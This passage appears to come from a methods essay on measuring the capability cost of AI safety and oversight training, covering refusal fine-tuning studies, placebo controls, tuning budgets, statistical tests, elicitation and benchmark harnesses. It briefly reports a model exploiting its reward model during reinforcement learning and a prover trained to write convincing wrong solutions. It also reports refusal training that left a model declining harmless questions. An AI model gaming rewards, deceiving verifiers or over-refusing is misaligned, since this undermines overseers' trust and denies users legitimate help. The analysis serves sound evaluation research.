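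Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with three 32-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason at length: s1.1, LIMO and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, with the same learning rate throughout. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a refusal and a single fixed line of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" The other, drawn from a collection called SafeChain, has long reasoning that varies with the question. The results for s1.1 on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA) were:

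| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The average fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and by 7.1 with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning when developers train for them in sequence. They tested the other two models on GPQA, with similar results:

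| Model | Points lost with DirectRefusal | Harmful answers | Points lost with SafeChain | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 23.2 | 60.4% → 0.8% | 7.1 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 | 50.7% → 6.3% | 1.0 | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 14.6 | 29.5% → 1.2% | 8.1 | 29.5% → 30.5% |

After fine-tuning on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8.1 points on GPQA without becoming any safer, so the loss can't be a trade-off for safety. Some of it may be chance, since 8.1 points is 16 questions out of 198. But the fine-tuning itself may have lowered the score, regardless of what it was meant to teach.

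The study had no control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless data. Every fine-tuned model was trained on refusals, and the only comparisons are with the reasoning model before safety training and the original model before reasoning training. Both recipes lowered reasoning scores, but the experiment can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of five passes over 1,000 examples unlike the model's own writing. DirectRefusal's one-line reasoning could easily teach a model to stop thinking early on every question. The model trained on it scored 8 points below the original model, which had never learned to reason at length.

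### Changing the style of the safety examples

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of style directly. They suspected that the loss comes from training a model on text that another model or a person wrote. Before safety training, they had the model restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples with the same settings as before.

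The main tests used s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and behaved safely on 38.3% of harmful prompts. After safety fine-tuning:

| Safety dataset | Points lost, original examples | Points lost, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
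| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples removed about three quarters of the 39.3-point capability loss from DirectRefusal, and the model stayed nearly as safe. On the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, it reduced the loss from 21.4 points to 8.3. Most of the DirectRefusal loss must come from how the examples were written, since the harmful questions and the decision to refuse stayed the same. A developer who attributed all 39.3 points to safety would overestimate its effect on capability by a factor of about four.

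Reasoning accuracy also depended on the amount of data, falling from 56.6% to 16.4% when the researchers increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. With the total fixed at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples went from 0% to 100%. The 16.4% and 29.0% results both seem to come from 600 original examples. If the conditions were otherwise identical, two runs of the same setup differed by more than 12 points, a larger gap than some of the effects under study.

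Ten examples were enough to teach s1.1-7B to refuse. It gave safe responses 89.3% of the time after training on ten examples from DirectRefusal, and 98.2% after ten from STAR-1. If capability losses grow with the number of examples, much of the measured safety tax could come from training long after the model had learned to refuse. The refusal was crude, though, since even with ten DirectRefusal examples the model answered only about half of a set of harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones.

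The evidence that rewriting reduces the accuracy loss is stronger than the evidence that drift causes it. Xie and colleagues measured drift by comparing each model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's, and found that models that drifted more were less accurate. But a model that answers a mathematics problem with a stock refusal will score badly on both measures, so both may reflect the same behaviour. Rewriting may also have lengthened the one-line reasoning, in which case length and wording changed together. On STAR-1, whose examples already contain careful reasoning, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. The study didn't include fine-tuning on neutral data, so the remaining 9 to 16 points could come from learning to refuse or from ordinary forgetting.

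One of its comparisons may also have a faulty baseline. The researchers repeated the DirectRefusal test with a small add-on to the model's weights instead of full fine-tuning. With rewritten examples, the model became 98.7% safe and lost no reasoning ability. With the original examples, it scored exactly the same as the untouched model on five of eight tests, including all three that make up the safety average. That training may have had almost no effect, or something may have gone wrong with it, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning ability the model would lose if the add-on were properly trained on the original examples.

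### InstructGPT and mixing in general data

Researchers saw this kind of loss before reasoning models existed. In 2022, OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT on human preferences made it worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the preference training greatly reduced the losses but did not remove all of them. Because the added text contains nothing about human preferences, the recovery suggests that the model had been losing skills it already had.

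Sun and colleagues, who treat safety training as a form of forgetting, call this remedy replay and point out that it needs more compute and has more settings to tune. They tested a version of it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, then repeating the training with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

| Test | Before | Safety examples only | Safety and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
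| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 34.2 | 23.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Resisting misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 |

The general examples restored factual recall and resistance to misleading wording, but they lowered science scores by about 11 points and undid nearly half of the improvement in refusing harmful requests. Even apparently harmless data can therefore reduce some abilities. Although there were equal numbers of general and safety examples, the general examples contained more than five times as much text. Adding them raised the total from 3.97 million tokens to 25.21 million and the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. Someone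 who compared the two runs without checking the amount of text could mistake the effect of more training for the effect of different content.

### The placebo arm

A drug trial gives one group a pill with no active ingredient, because people can change after taking any pill. Fine-tuning needs a similar control. In a placebo arm, researchers take a copy of the starting model and give it the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral examples, which have nothing to do with the method. Let A₀ be the starting model's accuracy, A_P the placebo model's and A_M the accuracy of the model trained with the method. Then

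$$A_0 - A_M = (A_0 - A_P) + (A_P - A_M)$$

The left side is the before-and-after loss. On the right, A₀ − A_P is the loss from fine-tuning of any kind, and A_P − A_M is the loss that belongs to the method. For the DirectRefusal result, A₀ was 63.4% and A_M was 32.5%. A suitable placebo would be 1,000 harmless questions with one line of fixed reasoning and a short answer, trained for five passes at the same learning rate. The scores below are invented:

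| Placebo model's accuracy | Loss from fine-tuning of this kind | Loss from learning to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 48% | 15.4 points | 15.5 points |
| 34% | 29.4 points | 1.5 points |

The published measurements fit any of these rows. Xie and colleagues' results make the bottom row more plausible than the top one, but their rewriting can't replace the control because it changed the refusals themselves.

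The choice of neutral data can bias the comparison in either direction. If the placebo examples are worked mathematics problems, the placebo model may get better at the test, and the method will appear to reduce capability more than it does. If the examples are sloppy or oddly formatted, they may do more damage than the method and hide a real loss. Researchers can guard against both errors by running two placebos, one in the style of the method's examples and one in the model's own style. If the two scores differ widely, style is affecting the results. Both placebos should match the method in number of examples, tokens and updates.

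A developer who must add refusals to a finished model with a given dataset will lose the full 30.9 points, whatever the cause. They can use the placebo to judge whether to look for better examples or to expect the loss with any dataset.

Pretraining studies face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave some of them about 1% extra text in which AI systems behave well. On one set of questions, the extra text reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Average capability after further training fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the text was added. The researchers suggest that part of this drop may come from adding any text at all to a mixture that its makers had tuned for several of the same benchmarks. They trained each model only once, so chance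 could also explain part of such a small gap.

The study already has a model that could help separate these explanations. Tice and colleagues trained it with the same amount of artificial text as the first model, in a broadly similar style, but about AI systems behaving badly instead of well. The main table of capability scores leaves this model out. If it also lost 2 to 4 points, the cause would probably be the added text in general and not the lesson about good behaviour.

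A control of this kind would also help explain the legibility tax, because the prover has to learn a second job and the correctness-only model does not. Researchers could keep two roles in the prover–verifier game but replace the sneaky one with a harmless task, such as rewording the problem. If accuracy still fell by nearly as much as in the original game, most of the tax would come from splitting training between two jobs. If accuracy recovered, the more likely cause would be learning to write convincing wrong solutions.

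## Tuning effort, repeated runs and error bars

Two training runs can use the same compute and data but differ in how well the researchers chose the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the initial model. A poor choice can lower a run's score by many points.

The baseline is often better tuned from the start, because training for correctness alone is a standard procedure whose default settings come from years of trial and error. A new oversight method has no such defaults and usually has more settings. In the prover–verifier game, for example, researchers must also choose the verifier's size, the number of rounds and the mix of old solutions. Suppose the baseline has three settings and the method has six, with three sensible values for each setting. Ten trials would then cover 37% of the baseline's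 27 combinations but only 1.4% of the method's 729. The method will probably end up with worse settings, which makes its measured capability cost too high.

The opposite happens when researchers tune their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper, which may have used a different model or dataset. Sometimes researchers tune neither method much, as seems to have happened in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

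### The expected best score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a method's score as a function of its tuning budget. Suppose researchers try N random combinations of settings and score each resulting model on validation problems, which they keep separate from the final test. For any n up to N, they can then estimate the best score that n trials would give on average:

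$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n - \hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

Here v runs over the observed scores, P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P̂(V < v) is the share that scored below v. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n do, so each share is raised to the power n. Subtracting the chance that all n trials score below v leaves the chance that the best one scores exactly v. The calculation uses trials the researchers have already run, so it needs no further training.

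In an invented example, random settings give these validation scores:

| | Poor settings | Decent settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 (50% of trials) | 75 (40%) | 77 (10%) |
| Constrained run | 55 (70% of trials) | 72 (25%) | 80 (5%) |

With five trials, the chance that the baseline's best score is 77 is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. The chance that it is 75 is 0.9⁵ − 0.5⁵ = 56%, and the remaining 3% is the chance that all five trials score 70. The expected best score is therefore 75.7. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

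| Trials | Baseline | Constrained run | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 60.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 76.8 | 77.1 | −0.4 |
| 50 | 77.0 | 79.4 | −2.4 |

When the constrained run and the baseline get five trials each, the method seems to lower capability by almost 5 points. With 50 trials each, it seems to raise capability by more than 2. Unequal numbers of trials widen the range. A critic who gave the constrained run five trials and the baseline 50 would report a loss of 6.0 points, and an inventor who did the reverse would report a gain of 3.7.

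In real experiments, the ranking of methods can change with the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a small neural network on a sentiment test. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with a budget of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did better with more. They also revisited a paper that compared keeping a pretrained language model's weights fixed with training them further. Fixed weights did better with budgets of roughly 6 hours to a day, as the paper had concluded, but further training did better with 10 days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later analysis of Dodge and colleagues' proposal, concludes that in general a small tuning budget may favour a smaller model and a large budget a bigger one.

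The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so it does not apply when researchers adjust the settings by hand after seeing each result. Its estimate is also slightly low when n is close to N, because it treats the trials as draws with replacement. With 50 recorded trials and n = 50, the draws miss the best trial 36% of the time.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison. If the baseline's search covers a narrow range around values that others have already found to work, five trials will tune it better than five trials will tune a new method. A developer who has to choose this month may accept that advantage, because the baseline really is easier to tune today. To find out how the method affects capability once people know how to use it, researchers should keep adding trials until more trials stop improving either result. The extra trials are a one-time development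 expense and don't count as a loss of capability.

### When researchers retuned the baselines

Machine learning has had this problem for years. In 2018, Gábor Melis and colleagues gave several language model designs the same large automatic search over settings. A standard LSTM, a design from the 1990s, did better than newer designs thought to have surpassed it. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues ran a similar check on metric learning, which trains models to judge how alike two images are. When they tuned every method in the same way, they found only small differences between methods, despite years of reported progress.

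Dodge and colleagues found that none of 50 papers picked at random from a 2018 language processing conference reported everything on their checklist of experimental details. They also estimated that the baselines in one published comparison had too small a tuning budget.

AlgoPerf, a competition for faster ways of training neural networks, is an example of a controlled comparison. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that each entry in the main category had to list its settings and the ranges to search, and use the same list for every task. The organisers tried five combinations per task and kept the fastest one that reached a target score. They repeated this five times with different random starting points and took the median. The baseline went through the same process, with settings that the organisers had tuned for those rules. The winner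 trained models about 28% faster on average than the baseline.

Repeating the runs changed some results. On one image-recognition task, the baseline and two other entries reached the target in at least one of the five repeats but missed it too often to be scored as successes. A researcher who ran a single repeat could have reported either a success or a failure.

The organisers also ran the tasks in two common software packages, which have different defaults for details such as the random starting weights. Without up-to-date features, one package could be up to 60% slower than the other. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that experiments can directly measure only specific implementations, not the abstract ideas behind them. Likewise, the measured capability cost of an oversight method is always that of one implementation.

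Scoring one entry took about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight processors. Few researchers could do the equivalent for the prover–verifier game, since five repeats of five trials would mean training the whole game 25 times. The rest can still report how many settings they tried for each system, which takes no extra training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and process reward models

Reward models that score each step of a solution are also called process reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried one while developing its reasoning model and gave it up. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it lists the attempt among its failures and offers these reasons:

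- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- The model being trained inevitably learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found that the reward model ranked finished answers well, but that its advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra compute it required.

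If DeepSeek's failure with step-by-step feedback reflects a general problem, such feedback has a capability cost in the kind of training that matters most to developers. But *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for the attempt and does not report how DeepSeek built the reward model, which settings it tried or how many runs it made. The only reward model it shows being exploited is a different one, which scored helpfulness. Those scores rose while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not imply that these approaches can't work.

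An experiment published three months later shows how much can depend on one choice that a tuning record would include. Reinforcement learning has to decide how much credit each step gets for what follows it. The usual method adds up the rewards of that step and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, instead used the lowest of those rewards, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. Suppose a wrong solution opens with three sensible planning steps and then makes two mistakes (the rewards are invented):

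| Step | Reward | Credit, summed | Credit, lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Plan 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Plan 3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| First mistake | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Second mistake | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With summed credit, training makes the first planning steps more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. The model can learn to keep planning without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. With credit based on the lowest reward, every step up to the first mistake becomes less likely, much as if a program had simply marked the final answer wrong.

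One study compared the usual way of assigning credit from process rewards, which sums the rewards for each step, with a version that uses only the lowest reward. It tested both on three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using a reward model trained on OpenAI's step labels. With summed rewards, training collapsed almost at once. With the lowest reward, the models did about as well as those trained on checked answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. A team that had tried only summing would have concluded that process rewards don't work.

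This does not prove that DeepSeek made that mistake, because DeepSeek does not say how it assigned credit. Cheng and colleagues were also promoting their own method, and they tested it on much smaller models and partly on very small tests (their best score on one competition, 82.5%, is 33 problems out of 40). *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) cites their result in support of a related method but does not replicate it. DeepSeek later trained a verifier for mathematical proofs and used it to improve the model that writes them, with a second check on whether the verifier's objections were real (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). This suggests that developers can sometimes manage the exploitation problem, although it was not a second attempt at process reward models.

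DeepSeek's work includes another early failure that later runs overturned. Reinforcement learning on correct answers, the technique behind its reasoning model, did nothing useful for the first two models DeepSeek tried, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. It worked on larger ones, and DeepSeek concluded that the technique depends heavily on the capacity of the starting model. But DeepSeek also used it to train a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. That model scored 22.3% on a competition test, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version, so size can't be the whole explanation.

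A negative result is informative if it comes with the number of trials, the ranges searched and each trial's score. If 50 varied trials produce a curve that flattens well below the baseline, the method probably has a real capability cost, but if the curve is still rising after three trials, the gap could be due to either the method or the settings. DeepSeek's report doesn't include enough information to tell which case its result resembles.

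DeepSeek's model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. To make the reasoning easier to read, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward in parallel runs. With the reward, performance was comparable on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. Whether the drop in coding reflects a real loss of capability depends on how much the scores vary by chance.

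### How much scores vary by chance

A language model picks each word partly at random, so its score varies between runs of the same test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those random choices. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each, scores varied by up to 15 points.

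Other details that papers often omit had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

The researchers then retested published models using the same procedure and each model's best temperature. Developers had built several of these models by further training R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model released by DeepSeek, with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average over ten seeds and the standard deviation, which measures how far single tests typically fall from the average.

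| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (the baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the baseline. Only DeepScaleR was reliably better on all the tests. The same noise could as easily make an oversight method appear to reduce capability by 10 points, or hide a real reduction of that size.

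Weak baselines were a second reason for inflated gains. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. That was 15.1 points above the raw model it started from (64.3%), but 3.5 points below a version trained to follow instructions that the raw model's developers had also released (82.9%).

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Averaging over the seeds removes most of the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness from the choice of problems or from training. The model might do better or worse on a different set of 30 problems, and repeating the test doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

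### Paired and unpaired comparisons

The uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems is easy to estimate. If a model solves a share p of N problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

About 95% of the time, a model's test score lies within 1.96 standard errors of what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. In Kim and Lee's test, the solver got 57.0% and the translator system 56.9% on 1,024 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If we treat the scores as independent, their difference has a standard error √2 times larger, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the capability cost then runs from about −4.2 to +4.4 points, so the test can't rule out a cost of 4 points.

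A paired comparison uses the same data better. If both systems attempt the same problems, the ones that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between them. Let b be the number of problems that only the baseline solves and c the number that only the constrained run solves. The capability cost is (b − c)/N, and when b and c are close its standard error is about √(b + c)/N. The less the two systems disagree, the smaller the error:

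| Problems that only one system solves | Standard error of the cost | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (the systems succeed or fail independently) | 2.2 points | ±4.3 |
| 20% | 1.4 points | ±2.7 |
| 5% | 0.7 points | ±1.4 |

In Kim and Lee's comparison, the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of problems, so the two systems gave different answers on only two. If the accuracy figures come from the same problems, a difference of one solved problem means that b is 1 and c is 0. The standard-error formula is unreliable for such small counts, but an exact calculation puts the capability cost below about half a point. A paired comparison can therefore rule out the 4-point cost that the unpaired one allows. An unpaired comparison would need tens of thousands of problems to be as precise.

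Their older result, a loss of 34.7 points in the rerun of the original game, is much too large to be due to chance in which problems they chose. Even the unpaired interval runs from about 31 to 39 points. But they report no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the loss would change if they trained on the same game again.

Tuning can also create a false gain, whose size depends on the standard error. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that all have a true accuracy of 57%, tests them on the same 1,024 problems and reports the best. If the errors are independent, the winner will score about 59.4% on average, and the best of 50 settings will score about 60.5%. If only the constrained run is tuned this way, its measured capability cost will be 2 or 3 points too low. Choosing the settings on validation problems and testing the winner once on new ones removes this bias.

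### Showing that a cost is small

Papers often report "no significant difference" as evidence that a method has no capability cost. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the cost were zero. With few problems or noisy runs, almost no result would be surprising, so a small enough experiment will find no significant cost for nearly any method.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first state a margin, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They start from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large and look for evidence against it. In practice, they calculate a 90% interval for the cost and check whether it lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% chance of error at each end.) With a margin of 2 points, the two kinds of test can disagree:

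| Estimated cost | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Kim and Lee, unpaired) | −3.5 to 3.7 | No | Not shown |
| 0.1 (Kim and Lee, paired) | −0.3 to 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 (invented) | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5.0 (invented) | 3.0 to 7.0 | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same estimate and the same significance test result, but only the second is evidence that the cost is small. In the third row, the cost is real but too small to matter by the researchers' own standard. If researchers are worried only about a loss of capability, they can check just the upper end of the interval, since a gain is no reason to reject the method.

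Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that fits their interval. They should also base it on what a loss of that size would mean to a user. A 2-point margin may be acceptable for a model that scores 57%, but for one that scores 98% it would allow the error rate to double.

Showing that two systems perform equivalently takes more data than most papers collect. Suppose two systems have the same true accuracy but get different scores on 20% of problems. With 1,024 problems, the 90% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points either side of the estimated difference, so an equivalence test with a 2-point margin can't pass even if the overall scores are identical. An 80% chance of passing would require about 4,300 problems.

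Testing on more problems does not reduce the random variation between training runs. If scores from repeated training runs of each system have a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), comparing one run of each gives a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many problems the researchers use. Three runs of each system reduce that minimum to 2.4 points. Passing an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would take more than a dozen runs of each, even if their averages were exactly equal.

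## Effort spent on drawing out each model's ability

Using more problems and repeated runs makes a score more precise, but the score still reflects the model's performance with only one prompt. With a better prompt, the same model might score 10 points higher. Researchers who compare a constrained run with a baseline often work harder to draw out one model's ability than the other's.

Let s(M, e) be the score of model M with set-up e, meaning its prompt, tools and limits. Let A(M) be the best score that a stated amount of effort would find for that model, and let u(M) = A(M) − s(M, e) be its shortfall with set-up e. If researchers test both models with the same set-up, then

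$$\text{measured cost} = \big[A(\text{baseline}) - A(\text{constrained})\big] + \big[u(\text{constrained}) - u(\text{baseline})\big]$$

If a prompt leaves the constrained run 6 points below its best score and the baseline 1 point below its best, it adds 5 points to the measured capability cost. Using the same prompt for both is therefore fair only if it suits them equally well.

### The levers

| Lever | How it can favour the baseline | How it can favour the constrained run |
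|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout of the prompt | The prompt comes from a benchmark that developers have used for years on ordinary models | The prompt repeats instructions from the method's training, which the baseline never saw |
| Worked examples | The examples are terse, and the method taught the model to write out every step | The examples are in the style that the method taught |
| Reasoning budget | The constrained run writes longer solutions and hits the limit | The baseline reasons at greater length and hits the limit |
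| Tools, such as a calculator or code runner | The tool's format matches the baseline's training | The method included practice with the tool |
| Scaffolding, the program that runs the model through a long task | The program keeps the model's private reasoning between steps | The program keeps only visible notes, and the method taught the model to write good ones |
| Light fine-tuning on the task's format | Only the baseline gets it | Only the constrained run gets it |

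The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers most of these levers and adds best-of-n and teams of models that criticise each other. It reports that good elicitation can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five to twenty times. Training compute has recently grown five-fold a year, so that improvement equals one to nearly two years of growth. Uneven elicitation could therefore create an apparent capability cost of that size or hide a real one.

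### When one prompt suits one model better

Small formatting changes can alter scores substantially. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, cites findings that relabelling multiple-choice options from (A) to (1) can change accuracy by about 5 points, and that the formatting of a prompt with worked examples can change it by up to 76 points. A change that raised both models' scores equally would not affect the measured cost, but models often respond differently to the same change.

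In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five commercial and open models from 2024 on eight datasets, first with a standard prompt and then after searching automatically for better instructions for each model. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.23, where 1 means the order stays the same, 0 means the two orders are unrelated and −1 means the order reverses. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the best after the search but not with the standard prompt. The researchers did not repeat the searches, so chance may explain some of the reordering, and the search made a few models worse. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with scores up 6% on average and rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks.

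A prompt can lose its effect when training changes. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout part of a model's training data. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 6% accuracy with the original data and 17% with the edited data. "Think step by step" gave 12% and 15%, respectively. The phrase works because the model has seen it next to careful reasoning, and any phrase could have the same effect.

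An oversight method also changes which prompts a model has seen in training. In the prover–verifier game, the helpful prover was trained with instructions to write a detailed explanation for a student. A plain benchmark prompt may not bring out what it learned, and the game's own prompt would be new to a model trained on other instructions.

### Raw models that look weak

The risk of underestimating a baseline is greatest when it is a raw language model with no further training. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of 500 competition problems. They then fixed the first two tokens of every answer (a full stop with two line breaks, then the word "Okay") and let the model write the rest. Accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-14B, a different opening raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

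The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems with each opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. This took about 9,600 answers, far less computation than a training run. The Olmo opening also made answers longer, from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but it still helped when the researchers cut both sets of answers to the same length.

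Suppose an oversight method takes the same raw model to 70% (an invented figure). Compared with the 42% baseline, the method would seem to raise capability by 28 points, but compared with the 78% baseline, it would seem to lower it by 8. The correct figure could lie in between, because nobody has yet searched for a good opening for the constrained run.

A parallel run is less prone to this error but not free of it. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's useful opening from 14% to 65%, so it partly taught the model how to begin. If the helpful prover in the original prover–verifier experiment learned a worse way to begin, a search over openings might recover some of the 20 points it lost.

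Other models need less help. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), base Qwen-2.5 models did about 60% better without the standard chat format in the prompt.

Elicitation does not explain every weak score, because some reflect missing ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a general technique that makes a raw model favour its more probable answers, but the technique did not consistently recover the gain from reinforcement learning. The researchers recovered 90.5% of the gain by substituting the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions in the text. This requires the trained model, so it does not show that a better prompt would have been enough.

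### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A harness, the program that connects the model to the game, passes it each position and returns its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for one model on two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
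| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it fits in the context window. Extra compute does not explain the adapter's higher scores, since its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run on the Standard harness.

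OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the tokens it wrote by a factor of six. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

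According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Changing the harness for Astra accounts for 37 points of that 92-point gap.

A claimed capability cost of 3 points is much smaller than this 37-point effect. If the constrained run and the baseline used different harnesses, or one harness suited one of them better, the actual cost could be several times larger, or there could be a gain instead. The effect will usually be smaller than 37 points, because memory matters more in a long game than in a single mathematics question, but researchers can't assume that it is smaller than 3.

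Even when the constrained run and the baseline use the same harness, the measured capability cost can depend on which harness that is. A method that teaches a model to write its reasoning down clearly should help most when the harness keeps only the model's visible notes. In an invented example, the constrained run might score 60% and the baseline 55% on the Standard harness, but 90% and 97% on the adapter. The method would then have a capability cost of −5 points on the Standard harness and 7 points on the adapter. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, one to compare models through a single minimal interface and the other to show how well each model does with its provider's own features.

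### Refusals

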